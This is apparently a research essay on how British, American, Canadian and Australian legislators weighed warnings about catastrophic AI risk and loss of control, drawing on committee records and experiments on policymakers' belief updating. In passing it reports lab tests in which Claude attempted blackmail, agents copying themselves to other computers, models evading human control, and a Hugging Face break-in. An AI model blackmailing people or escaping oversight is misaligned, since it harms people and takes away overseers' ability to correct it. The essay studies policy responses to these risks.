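
The committee lists loss of control among other risks, writing that the risks of "misuse, loss of control, cyber-attacks and other harms" may outpace people's ability to understand and limit them. It gives no probability in that passage or in its summary, whereas the peers of 2024 rated dangers by severity and date. The summary also does not use the words extinction, existential or superintelligence. The committee's first concern is who decides which risks society should accept. It says these decisions belong to the government, answerable to Parliament, and no longer to companies.

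That meant members did not have to agree on how likely a catastrophe is. It also leaves the hardest judgement to whoever writes the thresholds, who will have to decide whether a 1% chance of losing control of a system is tolerable.

The committee proposes five approaches and says that none is enough alone: targeted laws for known risks, a general legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. Digital rights give people a remedy after a company has harmed them, which suits discrimination or a stolen likeness. Criminal penalties deter people who would use a model to build a weapon. Neither does much about a system that escapes its developer's control, since prison cannot deter a model and a remedy after a catastrophe might come too late for anyone to claim it. The duty to prevent harm and the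 convention matter most for loss of control, because the duty would cover dangers that nobody has thought to list and the convention might reach developers abroad. The committee has asked for evidence on a convention to be negotiated during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

Open models pose a problem for all five, because nobody can withdraw them once people have downloaded them. The committee notes that Chinese developers increasingly release models this way, and that British firms will probably adopt them because they are cheap.

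None of the ten gaps concerns jobs, although jobs were half the title of the spring inquiry. This omission gives some support to the distraction argument, but the committee had already held an inquiry on work, and it gave digital rights their own chapter in the safety report.

### The human rights committee's route to similar rules

Two months before the business committee reported, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, proposed some of the same measures on human rights grounds. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) concentrates on "the real damage AI systems may do" to three rights: equality, privacy, and an effective remedy for people who have been harmed. Its examples are present harms, including sexual deepfakes of women and girls, profiling of prisoners that falls hardest on ethnic minorities, software that flags workers for discipline without good reason,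 and face scanning in public places.

The committee had also heard about superhuman AI. In December 2025 the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked Roman Yampolskiy what such machines would mean for the human race, in a session whose eight questions were split between him and Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor. By September 2026 the committee's chair was Sobel, who had introduced his bill to ban superintelligence six days before the report appeared. His private conviction did not decide what the committee wrote, and the report kept to the subject set for the inquiry rather than turning to extinction.

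The human rights committee's recommendations nevertheless overlap with the business committee's. The News International's *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats* (2026) reports that the human rights committee wants a single independent regulator with enforcement powers, which would evaluate models before public release. Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026) adds that the regulator would cover the entire AI supply chain. The human rights committee starts with developers for reasons of fairness, because large firms pass legal liability on to the smaller organisations that use their products and are less able to prevent harm. The business committee wanted evidence before release for the sake of trust and security.

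An evaluation designed for one purpose may not serve the other, though. A test of whether a hiring model marks down Black applicants would not show whether an agent can copy itself to another computer. A regulator with both jobs and a limited staff would have to choose which to prioritize, and the two reports would support opposite choices.

### Witnesses or events

The dates give a rough idea of what changed the committee's focus. After hearing from Hall and Lawrence in April, the committee saw assurance as an industrial opportunity and was not much alarmed. Between 8 July and 22 September, members learned of the break-in, Coxon's resignation and the companies' own calls for restraint, and their department was reorganised. By the end of that period, the committee was asking about failures of human control. The witnesses who testified in October spoke too late for their evidence to have caused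 that shift, but some may have contributed through earlier public statements. Kokotajlo, for example, had been warning in public for years.

Sir Ken McCallum, head of MI5, gave a speech on the day of the hearing, too late to influence the committee's questions but in time for its report. The report cites his remarks on rogue actors' interest in AI for attack planning and biological weapons. He was warning about misuse by people. *AI giants face UK parliament over safety and regulation* (Smith, 2026) and reports by other broadcasters covered the speech and the hearing as one story. The committee did much the same in its notice the next day, which attributed the new inquiry to "another week" of whistleblower testimony, resignations and security warnings.

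The former employees probably gave the committee more detail, the point about the whistleblower gap, and more confidence. The committee's statement that AI is outrunning people's ability to manage its risks cites a few low-numbered questions, probably from the former employees' panel. MPs might have written the sentence without hearing from them. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing that MPs had the day before the session, also set out the risks and the disagreements about how likely they are.

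Byrne's own questions show how large the change was. In July he had asked a minister how to reduce dependence on American AI. On 30 November he questioned the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, at the Liaison Committee, where the chairs of Commons committees examine the Prime Minister. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he said that companies were starting to use AI to improve AI "without humans in the loop", which created a new risk of loss of control. Kokotajlo had described companies' plan to do this to the US Senate, but Byrne attributed his concern to the past month's debate.

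Burnham did not promise a bill but answered with four principles: human control at every level, transparency about risks and incidents, independent verification, and AI for good. Byrne told him that they echoed the committee's report, and transparency and independent verification do closely match its third and sixth gaps. But Burnham said his intervention came from conversations with the leading companies and other leaders, and from the AI Security Institute, whose letter the day before had warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. He also said the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

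## Experiments and surveys on legislators and the public

Committee records cannot show how much each of the summer's events shifted the attention of Liam Byrne's committee towards loss of control of AI. Experiments separate causes better because researchers randomly assign messages to participants, so a large difference between the groups afterwards is almost certainly due to the message.

None of the experiments described here gave legislators a warning about extinction. Some gave legislators other messages about AI, some gave the public warnings about extinction, and others studied politicians on subjects other than AI, such as taxes and schools.

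### Stories and fact sheets by email

In late 2021 Schiff and Schiff, two political scientists at Purdue University, worked with an AI think tank to email all roughly 7,300 US state legislators. They randomly assigned each legislator one of six versions of the email. Each version contained a story, expert information with a fact sheet, or only background on the think tank, and presented AI as a matter of either economic and technological competition or ethics. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software, and another was about competition with China.

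Schiff and Schiff counted a legislator as engaged if the office clicked through to the material, clicked to register for a webinar that December, or attended it. Compared with the background-only email, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%, according to *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*. These are relative increases, so if 100 of every 1,000 offices had responded to the background email, about 128 would have responded to the expert information and 134 to the story. The researchers treat the two as equally effective. The ethical emails did as well as the economic ones, regardless of the legislator's party. Engagement was higher in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions, and in states that had not yet passed laws on AI.

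The experiment measured attention only weakly, since clicking a link takes a second and an assistant may have done it. The background email linked only to the think tank's website, so some of the increase may show that people prefer a link about AI to one about an organisation. The emails also went out a year before ChatGPT, when few legislators had heard much about AI. Still, the experiment suggests that a legislator's office will open a fact sheet about as readily as a story, which is mildly encouraging for people who warn about catastrophic risk, since they have no case like Robert Williams's to write about.

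### How politicians revise their estimates

Opening an email does not show that a politician has changed their mind, and the best evidence on how politicians change their minds comes from subjects other than AI. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, ran two experiments with Brazilian municipal leaders. In one, 764 officials, most of them mayors, guessed how much a programme for young children would raise test scores. They could then give up tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States to learn the result of a real trial. They gave up tickets worth about $36 on average. Those who saw a result moved their estimates towards it, and moved them further when the trial was large, though about a quarter did not change their estimates at all. On average, the officials showed no sign of interpreting the results to fit their existing beliefs.

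In the other experiment, Hjort and colleagues invited 881 mayors, chosen at random from 1,818, to a 45-minute session on trials of reminder letters to taxpayers. About 38% came. Between 15 and 24 months later, 32% of towns whose mayors were not invited were using such letters, and attending the session had raised the chance by 10 percentage points. Because most invited mayors did not attend, the invitation raised the chance by only about 0.38 × 10 ≈ 4 points, which is the relevant figure for planning a round of briefings.

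Reminder letters are cheap, and a Brazilian mayor can adopt them without persuading a legislature. They had also been tested in trials, whereas nobody can run a trial of whether people would keep control of a superintelligent system.

When evidence is uncertain, officials tend to treat it as firmer than it is. For a quantity such as the effect of a programme, Bayes' rule can take this form:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (result − old estimate)

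Here k is the variance (a measure of uncertainty) of the old estimate divided by the sum of the variances of the old estimate and the result. Suppose an official expects an effect of 3, with a variance of 1, and then reads a study that found 5. If the study's variance is also 1, k is 1/2 and the new estimate should be 4. If its variance is 9, k is 1/10 and the estimate should rise only to 3.2.

In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) tested how government officials, aid workers and researchers respond to new evidence, with 162 of the participants recruited at workshops run by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a programme, saw results of varying size and precision, and then assigned probabilities again. They largely ignored the confidence intervals, which show how precise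 a result is, and changed their estimates more in response to good news than bad. Together, these biases could lead them to expect an effect almost 10% larger than Bayes' rule would justify, with a range of uncertainty 31% too narrow. The researchers did no better than the officials. Participants did better when they were given the size of the study instead of a confidence interval.

Senator Blumenthal made a similar mistake in July 2023, when he shortened Yoshua Bengio's forecast of human-level AI. A witness with an uncertain forecast might therefore do better to explain how little evidence supports it than to give a range. But the officials Vivalt and Coville studied were mostly programme staff, not elected politicians, and their optimism about aid projects does not show which way a legislator would err about AI.

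### Evidence that offends a politician's views

Elected politicians can also misread figures that conflict with their politics. In a 2014 experiment, 954 Danish city councillors compared made-up satisfaction scores for two suppliers of a public service, such as schools. One supplier was plainly better. When the labels were A and B, about three-quarters of the councillors picked the better supplier. Other councillors saw the same figures with the labels "public" and "private". Those whose opinions on privatisation fitted the figures were right 84–98% of the time, while those whose opinions clashed with them most were right 38–61% of the time.

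In one version of a related test, more evidence widened the gap between the two camps from 28 percentage points with one set of figures to 50 with five, mainly because the councillors who already agreed with the figures got better at reading them. A sample of Danish citizens showed a similar bias, which suggests that researchers can learn something about politicians from experiments on the public. Lee, Nyhan and colleagues (2021), in *More Accurate, But No Less Polarized*, likewise found that American officials knew more facts than the public but disagreed along party lines just as much.

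American evidence on experts is more hopeful. In *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, Lee (2021) found that local and state policymakers moved their positions towards expert evidence regardless of their party or which way the evidence pointed. Hicks, Bondi and colleagues reproduced his results almost perfectly in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*. The Danish and American findings can both be right. Danish parties have argued about privatisation for years, so a councillor reading about a private school already has a side to defend. A legislator without a party line on superintelligence has less reason to resist what an expert says.

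Vivalt, Coville and KC (2024), in *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, asked policymakers to choose between education programmes. The policymakers would accept a programme that raised enrolment by 5.4 percentage points less if a local expert recommended it. Most programmes raise enrolment by less than that. If this holds for AI, a Canadian committee would probably give extra weight to Bengio because he works in Montreal, whether or not he knows more than a foreign witness.

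Legislators also take cues from one another. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, the political scientist Adam Zelizer described an experiment with about 75 members of a southern state legislature. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills and randomly decided what information members received. The interviewer summarized that lawmakers follow their best-informed colleagues, so a briefing can influence people who never attended it.

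### How AI acquires party lines

If legislators are more open to experts on questions their parties have not settled, it matters how long AI remains unsettled. For *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff invited 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 to take a survey about AI. Only 129 offices in 44 states replied, about 2%, and people who answer a survey on AI are probably more interested in it than their colleagues. They therefore combined the survey with four case studies of AI regulation enacted in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. The survey and the case studies both pointed to broad support for AI regulation from both parties in 2019–22, even for regulation one might expect to divide them.

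Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can make a new issue partisan: how people define the problem, which remedy they propose, who campaigns for it, and which existing policy area it falls into. Early advocates avoided partisan conflict on all four. They brought in academics, suggested flexible rules, and practised what the researchers call subsystem shopping, attaching a new issue to the policy area with the friendliest politics. Mark Beall's 2025 testimony can be read as another example, since he raised loss of control before a committee on China, and China worries both parties.

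They argue that such opportunities have become rarer since 2022, as AI became tied to issues associated with one party, lobbyists became better organised, and legislators moved on to stronger rules. The trend is not complete, because both House bills on frontier models in July 2026 had sponsors from each party. Those bills dealt with shutdowns, audits and incident reports, which are probably easier for both parties to accept than a ban.

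The widest survey of federal legislators is an amateur one that relied on AI. Its creator used Anthropic's Claude to search for public statements about AI by every member of Congress, then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to score each member on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about existential risk and how much they emphasised competition with China. The search found nothing substantial from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. Only about 20 members, from both parties, took AGI seriously, and about a third of them worried mainly about losing to China. Most of those with the highest scores for concern about existential risk were Democrats, although the survey also classed the Republicans Hawley and Nathaniel Moran as concerned about safety.

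The scores are rough. Jill Tokuda appears on the list because of very few statements, including a question like the one she asked at the China committee's hearing in 2025. The results also depend on how the creator worded the instructions to GPT-4o, and the creator spot-checked only some of them. The main limitation is that the method measures only what members say in public, so the congressional staff who told Orpheus in 2023 that they worried about extinction but had no plans to work on it would have scored nothing.

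### Whether the public leads Congress

Campaigners can also try to reach legislators through voters. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) compared tweets about AI from 2017 to 2019, by the public and by members of Congress, with New York Times articles from the same period. Schiff sorted them by whether they treated AI as a source of innovation and growth, an ethical and social problem, or a contest between countries.

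| Source, 2017–19 | Items about AI | Innovation | Ethics | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public tweets | 4,895,518 | 19% | 5% | 4% |
| Congress tweets | 1,477 | 28% | 28% | 13% |
| New York Times articles | 5,773 | 90% | 68% | 69% |

An item can belong to more than one category or to none, and newspaper articles are long enough to cover several. Schiff then used a method that predicts each group's attention to AI from its own recent attention and that of the other groups. When the public tweeted more about AI, Congress tended to do so afterwards, and no other pair of groups showed as strong a link. The link appeared only when the public discussed AI in general or its economic side, not its ethics.

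As he acknowledges, this is weak evidence of causation, because a news story could reach the public first and Congress a little later. Members of Congress also tweeted about AI less than once a year on average. The ethics result may be explained by members already paying attention to the subject. They raised ethics in 28% of their tweets about AI, against 5% for the public, so it probably reached them by another route, such as advocates or committee work. The data end before ChatGPT, and the categories did not include warnings about extinction.

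### The distraction argument

A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*. This is the best-known form of the distraction argument. The Lords accepted a version of it in 2018 and 2024, and Leach made a related complaint about the US Senate.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break the argument into steps. Talk of existential risk is supposed to have four effects:

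- it increases hype about AI and investment in it
- it lets technology executives dominate the debate while they argue for self-regulation
- it lets companies steer discussion towards future risks
- it leads politicians to write proposals about future AI

If it does all this, the argument goes, then it distracts people from the harms AI is causing now.

The argument is coherent, so its conclusion depends on whether each step is true. Swoboda and colleagues note that investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but think ChatGPT explains this better than warnings of doom do. More money might also pay for work on present harms. They point out that academics, politicians and others signed the extinction statement as well as executives. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, and that is a reason to check the reasoning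 independently. The record supports Swoboda and colleagues on self-regulation, at least, since Sam Altman asked the Senate for licensing in the same month he signed the statement.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk distract people from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Each group read five headlines with short summaries about either catastrophic risks, immediate harms or the benefits of AI, except for a control group, which read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then judged what effects AI could have, how likely those effects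 were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

| Rating | Experiment and scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February, 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February, 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
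| | June, 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May, 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | May, 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly no |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The correction accounts for the differences that appear by chance when researchers test many outcomes. Only one of the seven estimates about immediate harms is negative. It just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the larger June experiment did not replicate it. If the headlines had distracted people from present harms, most of the seven should have been negative. People in every group thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, though they rated the potential impact of the two about the same.

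Five headlines are limited exposure, and people who take paid surveys are not legislators. But the main limitation is that a rating scale does not force a choice between risks. Someone can rate both bias and extinction nine out of ten, whereas a committee with two hours must divide the time between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point, that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but does not show what happens to agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes cautiously concluded that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

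Whether attention to catastrophic risk takes time from present harms depends largely on whether an institution spends more time on AI overall. Suppose a committee spends ten hours a year on AI, all on present harms. If warnings of extinction lead it to spend 20 hours, six of them on catastrophe, present harms gain four hours. If the total stays at ten and catastrophe still takes six, present harms lose six. The Canadian ethics committee resembles the first case, since Luc Thériault proposed its study in response to the extinction statement and it went on to hear about chatbots and delusions. The Bletchley summit looks more like the second, because three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk.

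Evidence from 2023, when warnings of catastrophic risk first spread widely, does not show that present harms lost funding or policy attention. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and jobs. In August, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. That was almost four times as much per year as the foundation's 2021 grant to the group, although foundations plan grants months ahead, so the warnings had little time to affect it.

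### The case for leading with nearby harms

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue for raising AI risks close to home first, even for people who think catastrophic risks also deserve attention. Governments act on what voters think is important, and voters rank AI well below problems such as war and unemployment. In the paper's view, warnings of extinction will not change this, because people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to care about things unconnected to their lives. A parent, however, can easily imagine a child confiding in a chatbot. The paper predicts that once people are worried about jobs and children, their demands for action will give politicians a reason to adopt rules that also reduce the gravest risks.

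Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025, using 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking which of four messages would most and least move them to take action, such as signing a petition. Messages about jobs ranked highest, followed by those about children, then weapons of mass destruction, then inequality and mental health. Messages about existential risk ranked last. The three messages about children varied least in how compelling people found them, so wording mattered less for that theme.

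The method ranks messages against one another, so it cannot show how many people a message would move, and respondents did not have to act on their views. A message that comes last of six may still be persuasive. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, about the same share as their own survey found for jobs (57%) and for relationships (60%). Three messages are also a small sample of the ways to talk about a theme, and one poorly received line about an AI therapist lowered the whole mental health score.

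Jobs was the winning theme, but it would make a poor subject for a petition. In focus groups, people who worried about their jobs rarely thought of political action and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. Children are the safer choice on this evidence, and search data support it, since searches for "AI regulation" rose only when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots in August 2025. Schiff's finding that Congress follows the public on economic subjects slightly supports choosing jobs, but his economic category was mainly about growth and innovation, not unemployment.

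Hoes and Gilardi's results also count against the claim that people shut out warnings of extinction. After reading the headlines, their participants thought AI more capable of catastrophe. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found a larger change at Harvard, where an audience heard a talk and a two-sided conversation on the subject. The median estimate of existential risk from AI developed unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%, and people who knew least beforehand moved most. The odds rose from 1:1 to 7:3, a factor of about 2.3. The same change in odds would raise a legislator's estimate from 5% to about 11%. But the audience had chosen to attend an event on AI and extinction, half already put the risk at 50% or more, and the study had no comparison group.

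Trippenbach and colleagues studied how to mobilise large numbers of voters, which is a different task from persuading one legislator in a meeting. In that second task, ControlAI collected signatures from more than 100 British parliamentarians with a statement that mentioned extinction. The 1983 television film *The Day After* is an awkward example for Trippenbach and colleagues because it moved the public on nuclear war, which threatens far more people than any chatbot. They reply that nuclear war was not abstract, because people had seen what happened to Hiroshima and many remembered the bombing of their own cities. By that reasoning, warnings about AI should work better after an incident that people can picture, so the ranking could change. They ran their test nine months before the Hugging Face break-in.

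## What the inquiries have in common and where they differ

The experiments suggest that legislators can learn from experts on subjects their parties have not yet fought over. Inquiries are a harder test, because members have little time and must decide what to endorse. For each outcome, the last column of the table gives the strongest explanation that does not depend on a witness having persuaded anyone.

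| Case | Starting concern | Evidence heard | Change in questions | Change in commitment | Strongest rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lords AI committee, 2017–18 | Jobs, data monopolies, ethics | Expert authority, sceptical of general AI | Weapons rose, general AI did not | None on general AI | Members had asked for practical solutions |
| Senate Judiciary hearings, 2023–24 | Jobs, fraud, elections | Experts, a reported test, insiders | Rose for Blumenthal, little for others | Draft framework, no vote | Extinction statement and private talks between hearings |
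| Commons science committee, 2022–24 | Bias, transparency | Experts | High in the first session, low in the last | One challenge in twelve, then a modest recommendation | Government advisers gave the same warnings |
| Lords communications committee, 2023–24 | Language models over three years | Experts who disagreed, industry | Towards probabilities and dates | Mandatory tests and warning signs | The government had already turned to frontier safety |
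| House China committee, June 2025 | Competition with China | Laboratory tests, experts | Four of 14 members raised loss of control | None by the committee | Some members arrived concerned |
| Senate hearing with parents, September 2025 | Children's safety | Personal testimony | Little, as members already agreed | GUARD Act within six weeks | Sponsors' long campaign on children |
| Canadian ethics committee, 2025–26 | Superintelligence, in Thériault's motion | Experts, an insider, personal testimony | Rose with witnesses, fell with the minister | No report so far | Thériault's prior concern |
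| UK private briefings, 2024–26 | Little familiarity with AI | Expert authority, laboratory tests | Peers raised superintelligence in debates | Signatures, then a bill | Volunteers, and colleagues' signatures |
| Congress, 2026 | Cyber security, China, earlier AI bills | Demonstrations, incident, a resignation | Hawley cited odds of extinction | Bills, an investigation | Sponsors had begun before the break-in |
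| UK business committee, 2026 | Growth and work | Incident, then insiders | Turned to failures of control | Report on ten gaps | Its department took on AI |

Legislators were readier to ask new questions than to make new commitments. Members in Ottawa, Washington and Westminster were willing to spend a session on superhuman AI, but then wrote or asked for something closer to their usual business.

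### Where each kind of evidence led

Witnesses appealed to expert authority almost everywhere, so that appeal has both the most successes and the most failures. It prompted a study in Canada, more than 100 signatures in Britain and probably Blumenthal's decision to back an agency. Most of the Canadian members responded only with questions. *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024) reports that Senator Schumer's forums drew more than 150 experts, but the appeal led to very little there. Most of the successes were steps that one legislator could take alone, whereas a joint document needs the agreement of colleagues who may not share the alarm.

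Experts' joint documents were more effective when they identified work that nobody was doing. The Lords communications committee thought concern about extinction was exaggerated, but it asked for warning indicators because the government's chief scientific adviser had said none existed.

Personal testimony preceded a bill in Washington and an offer to negotiate over deepfakes in Ottawa. Bills supported by such testimony could still stall, as the Kids Online Safety Act did in the House. All these witnesses described present harms, so their success is weak evidence about how to communicate a danger that has no victims yet.

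Laboratory demonstrations mostly led legislators to ask questions. Members in Washington and Ottawa asked about Claude's attempted blackmail, but no bill followed directly from either session. The results of testing Claude Mythos Preview had more effect, prompting the letter from 35 members of Congress. Those results concerned flaws in software that the members' constituents were already using. An official was responsible for dealing with such flaws, while nobody had that responsibility for blackmail by a chatbot.

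Insiders were most effective when they spoke about company honesty. Helen Toner's evidence led Hawley to ask about safety, but the Senate did not act on it, and he and Blumenthal took another year to introduce the Evaluation Act. In London, former employees testified about pressure to keep quiet, and five weeks later the business committee's report listed weak whistleblower protection. Jacob Coxon's resignation influenced Hawley and probably Ted Cruz, though Coxon had not testified to either senator's committee.

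The Hugging Face break-in is the only evidence in the table that preceded commitments from legislators with no earlier record on loss of control, such as Greg Casar and the British business committee. But it did not persuade the Senate Commerce Committee to schedule a hearing or the British government to back a ban.

### Persuasion, events or selection

These outcomes may have come about because witnesses changed members' minds, or because events changed their minds and witnesses supplied the words. Members who were already concerned may also have invited witnesses who agreed with them.

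These accounts differ on which members should become concerned, and when. If witnesses persuaded members, those with no earlier record of concern should express it after the testimony. If events changed members' views, the change should come before the witnesses speak, and members should then borrow the witnesses' phrases. If selection explains the concern, it should already appear in the motion or the chair's opening remarks, and few other members should take it up.

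Most of the cases fit at least two of these accounts. Blumenthal's change between May and July 2023 came after he had heard Sam Altman and after the extinction statement, and he helped choose the July witnesses. The parents' hearing fits both persuasion and selection, since its chair and its witnesses wanted much the same thing.

The British business committee is the best case for telling the explanations apart. The former employees testified too late to have caused its shift, and selection is a poor explanation because the committee had set out to study growth. The change in its department's remit explains why AI safety fell within its scope, but not why it asked about loss of control in particular. The summer's events are the most likely cause of the shift.

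The Canadian committee's questions suggest that members who raised superintelligence were already interested in it, rather than persuaded by witnesses. Luc Thériault, who proposed the study, was the only one of eight members to raise it with the minister. If nine witnesses had changed many minds, one or two others would probably have raised it too. But party roles also shaped what members asked, which weakens the inference.

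The Commons science committee's first session is the best case of witnesses persuading legislators. Written evidence was due before ChatGPT's release and the extinction statement, so neither can have prompted the witnesses to write about existential risk. The committee had not asked about it either, so the witnesses put it on the agenda, though government papers later shaped the committee's view of how likely it was.

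Events and earlier concern can combine, as they did in Congress in 2026. The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act had already drafted the bill when the break-in gave them a reason to call it urgent.

No single explanation covers all ten cases. Witnesses best explain what members discussed and the words they used. One peer, for example, repeated the briefers' line that developers grow AI. Earlier concern explains much of what the bills contained, while events explain when the bills appeared and why the few clear converts changed their minds.

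### Whether one set of harms displaced the other

Attention to present harms and to catastrophic risk mostly rose together, as in Hawley and Blumenthal's two bills and the Canadian study. In Britain, the Joint Committee on Human Rights and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported nine weeks apart, one on present harms and the other on frontier safety, and both wanted new duties on developers.

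When legislators gave less attention to both present harms and catastrophic risk, as in two of the 2025 hearings in Congress, it was usually because they focused on competition with China. The British government came closest to letting catastrophic risk displace present harms when it disbanded two advisory bodies while building up its safety institute. Parliament's committees pushed back by asking for more work on nearer-term harms.

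This comparison could miss some cases where concern about catastrophic risk displaced attention to present harms. If a committee never opened an inquiry into biased hiring software because its members were busy with superintelligence, there would be no transcript to examine. The cases rule out a general collapse of interest in present harms, but not smaller losses of this kind.

### A check against the Australian Senate

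This pattern was not drawn from the Australian Senate's 2024 inquiry, so that inquiry can be used to test the pattern. If the pattern holds, the committee's report should discuss catastrophic risk because witnesses raised it, but the recommendations should not address it, because no AI agent had yet attacked anybody. One member might have taken up the witnesses' proposed remedy, probably someone who had pushed for the inquiry. Any rule that covered the most powerful models would have come from the senators' irritation with technology companies, as Hawley's interest in safety did.

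David Pocock, an independent senator, proposed the Australian Senate committee, SmartCompany reported. The Senate's *Introduction and background* (2024) gives the committee's terms of reference, which name bias, discrimination, error, threats to democracy and environmental damage but do not mention catastrophe or loss of control. The committee received 245 public submissions and held six hearings between May and September. In its definitions, it compared artificial general intelligence to the machines in *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*, much as an American committee chair had done in 2019.

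The main witnesses on catastrophic risk were Greg Sadler of Good Ancestors, a charity that works on long-term problems, and Soroush Pour, who runs Harmony Intelligence, a firm that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Pour told senators that the next generation of models could pose "grave risks to public safety". Both wanted Australia to set up an AI safety institute. More than 40 Australian experts had asked for one in a joint submission, according to *AI Experts Call for National Safety Institute* (2024), a press release from Australians for AI Safety, the campaign for which Sadler is spokesman. Jay's separate letter, *Dear Senators, AI is an existential risk*, warned that many people played down the danger because it seemed fantastical.

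By contrast, Anton van den Hengel, a professor of machine learning, told senators in July that a focus on risk had made Australia slow to adopt AI, according to the University of Adelaide's *‘AI is the technology of our time’* (2024).

Pocock is the only senator the campaign quotes. After hearing what Britain and Canada spent on their institutes, he said, "That seems very doable to me." He was responding to the cost, and the remark does not show whether he had become more worried about catastrophe.

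The senators pressed Google, Meta and Amazon much harder on where their training data came from. They asked Amazon whether it trained AI on recordings from its Alexa speakers, and sent Google a list of 28 products, asking which had supplied users' data. The companies avoided many of the questions, and the committee complained about this repeatedly in its report.

*Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*, the risk chapter of the Australian Senate committee's final report, gives catastrophic risk four of its 36 paragraphs on particular dangers, compared with 14 for privacy and seven for bias and error. Those four paragraphs rely on written documents, including Sadler's submission, and do not quote his oral evidence or Pour's. They list "evading human control" among the dangers of frontier models. When the committee gives its own view, it uses the design of chemical weapons as its example and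 writes of preventing people from using AI for catastrophic purposes, but does not mention loss of control.

The Australian Senate's *Final report* (2024) makes 13 recommendations. None names catastrophic risk or proposes a safety institute, although the chapter on risk notes that witnesses had asked for one. The committee wanted a dedicated law on high-risk uses of AI, with general-purpose models on the list of such uses. As reasons for including these models, it cited secrecy, market power, the use of copyrighted and personal material without permission, the models' wide range of uses, and the companies' "disappointing avoidance" of its questions. Such a rule would subject frontier models to testing regardless of the senators' views on extinction.

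Only Pocock took up the witnesses' main request. In *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock* (2024), he quoted Sadler and recommended that the government fund a national safety centre in its next budget. In their *Dissenting report*, the two Coalition senators, McGrath and Reynolds, agreed that governing AI was among the century's greatest policy challenges but did not want rules to get in the way of AI's opportunities.

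The committee's behaviour therefore fit the pattern fairly well, though some of the predictions were easy. With 245 submissions and 13 recommendations, most requests were bound to be left out, so the omission of the safety institute is weak evidence for the pattern. The prediction that the member who proposed the inquiry would take up the remedy was riskier, as was the one about irritation with companies. But the outcome was public long before anyone could have stated the pattern from the later cases, so this test is weaker than a forecast would have been.

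Good Ancestors also asked for a small change to import rules to require safety screening of synthetic DNA, as described in its *Commonwealth Senate Inquiry on Adopting AI*. The request was practical and needed no belief in superintelligence, yet neither the committee nor Pocock recommended it, so a concrete proposal evidently isn't enough by itself to win a recommendation.

The Australian Government (2026) responded 16 months after the final report, choosing to build on existing laws instead of writing the dedicated one the committee wanted. It did provide A$29.8 million over four years for a safety institute, a request the committee had left out. The institute will test frontier models but not regulate anyone. Australia had promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024, three months before Sadler testified, to help create or expand such institutes, so the summit probably mattered more than the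 hearing. Jay complained in *A Response To The Australian Government's Response To The Senate AI Report* that the government was still ignoring the physical dangers of AI.

The Senate gave the committee more time to see whether generative AI would disrupt the American election of November 2024. The committee found that AI appeared to have had no significant effect, but it still endorsed its earlier recommendations on elections again. Legislators may be readier to make a commitment after an event than to drop one when an expected event does not occur.

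### Australia after an incident

A second Australian committee, with members from both houses, began work in 2026 after the opposition asked for it. The opposition's statement, *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (Hastie, Duniam and Violi, 2026), listed national security, productivity, competitiveness, living standards and data sovereignty. It came out a month after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in but did not mention loss of control.

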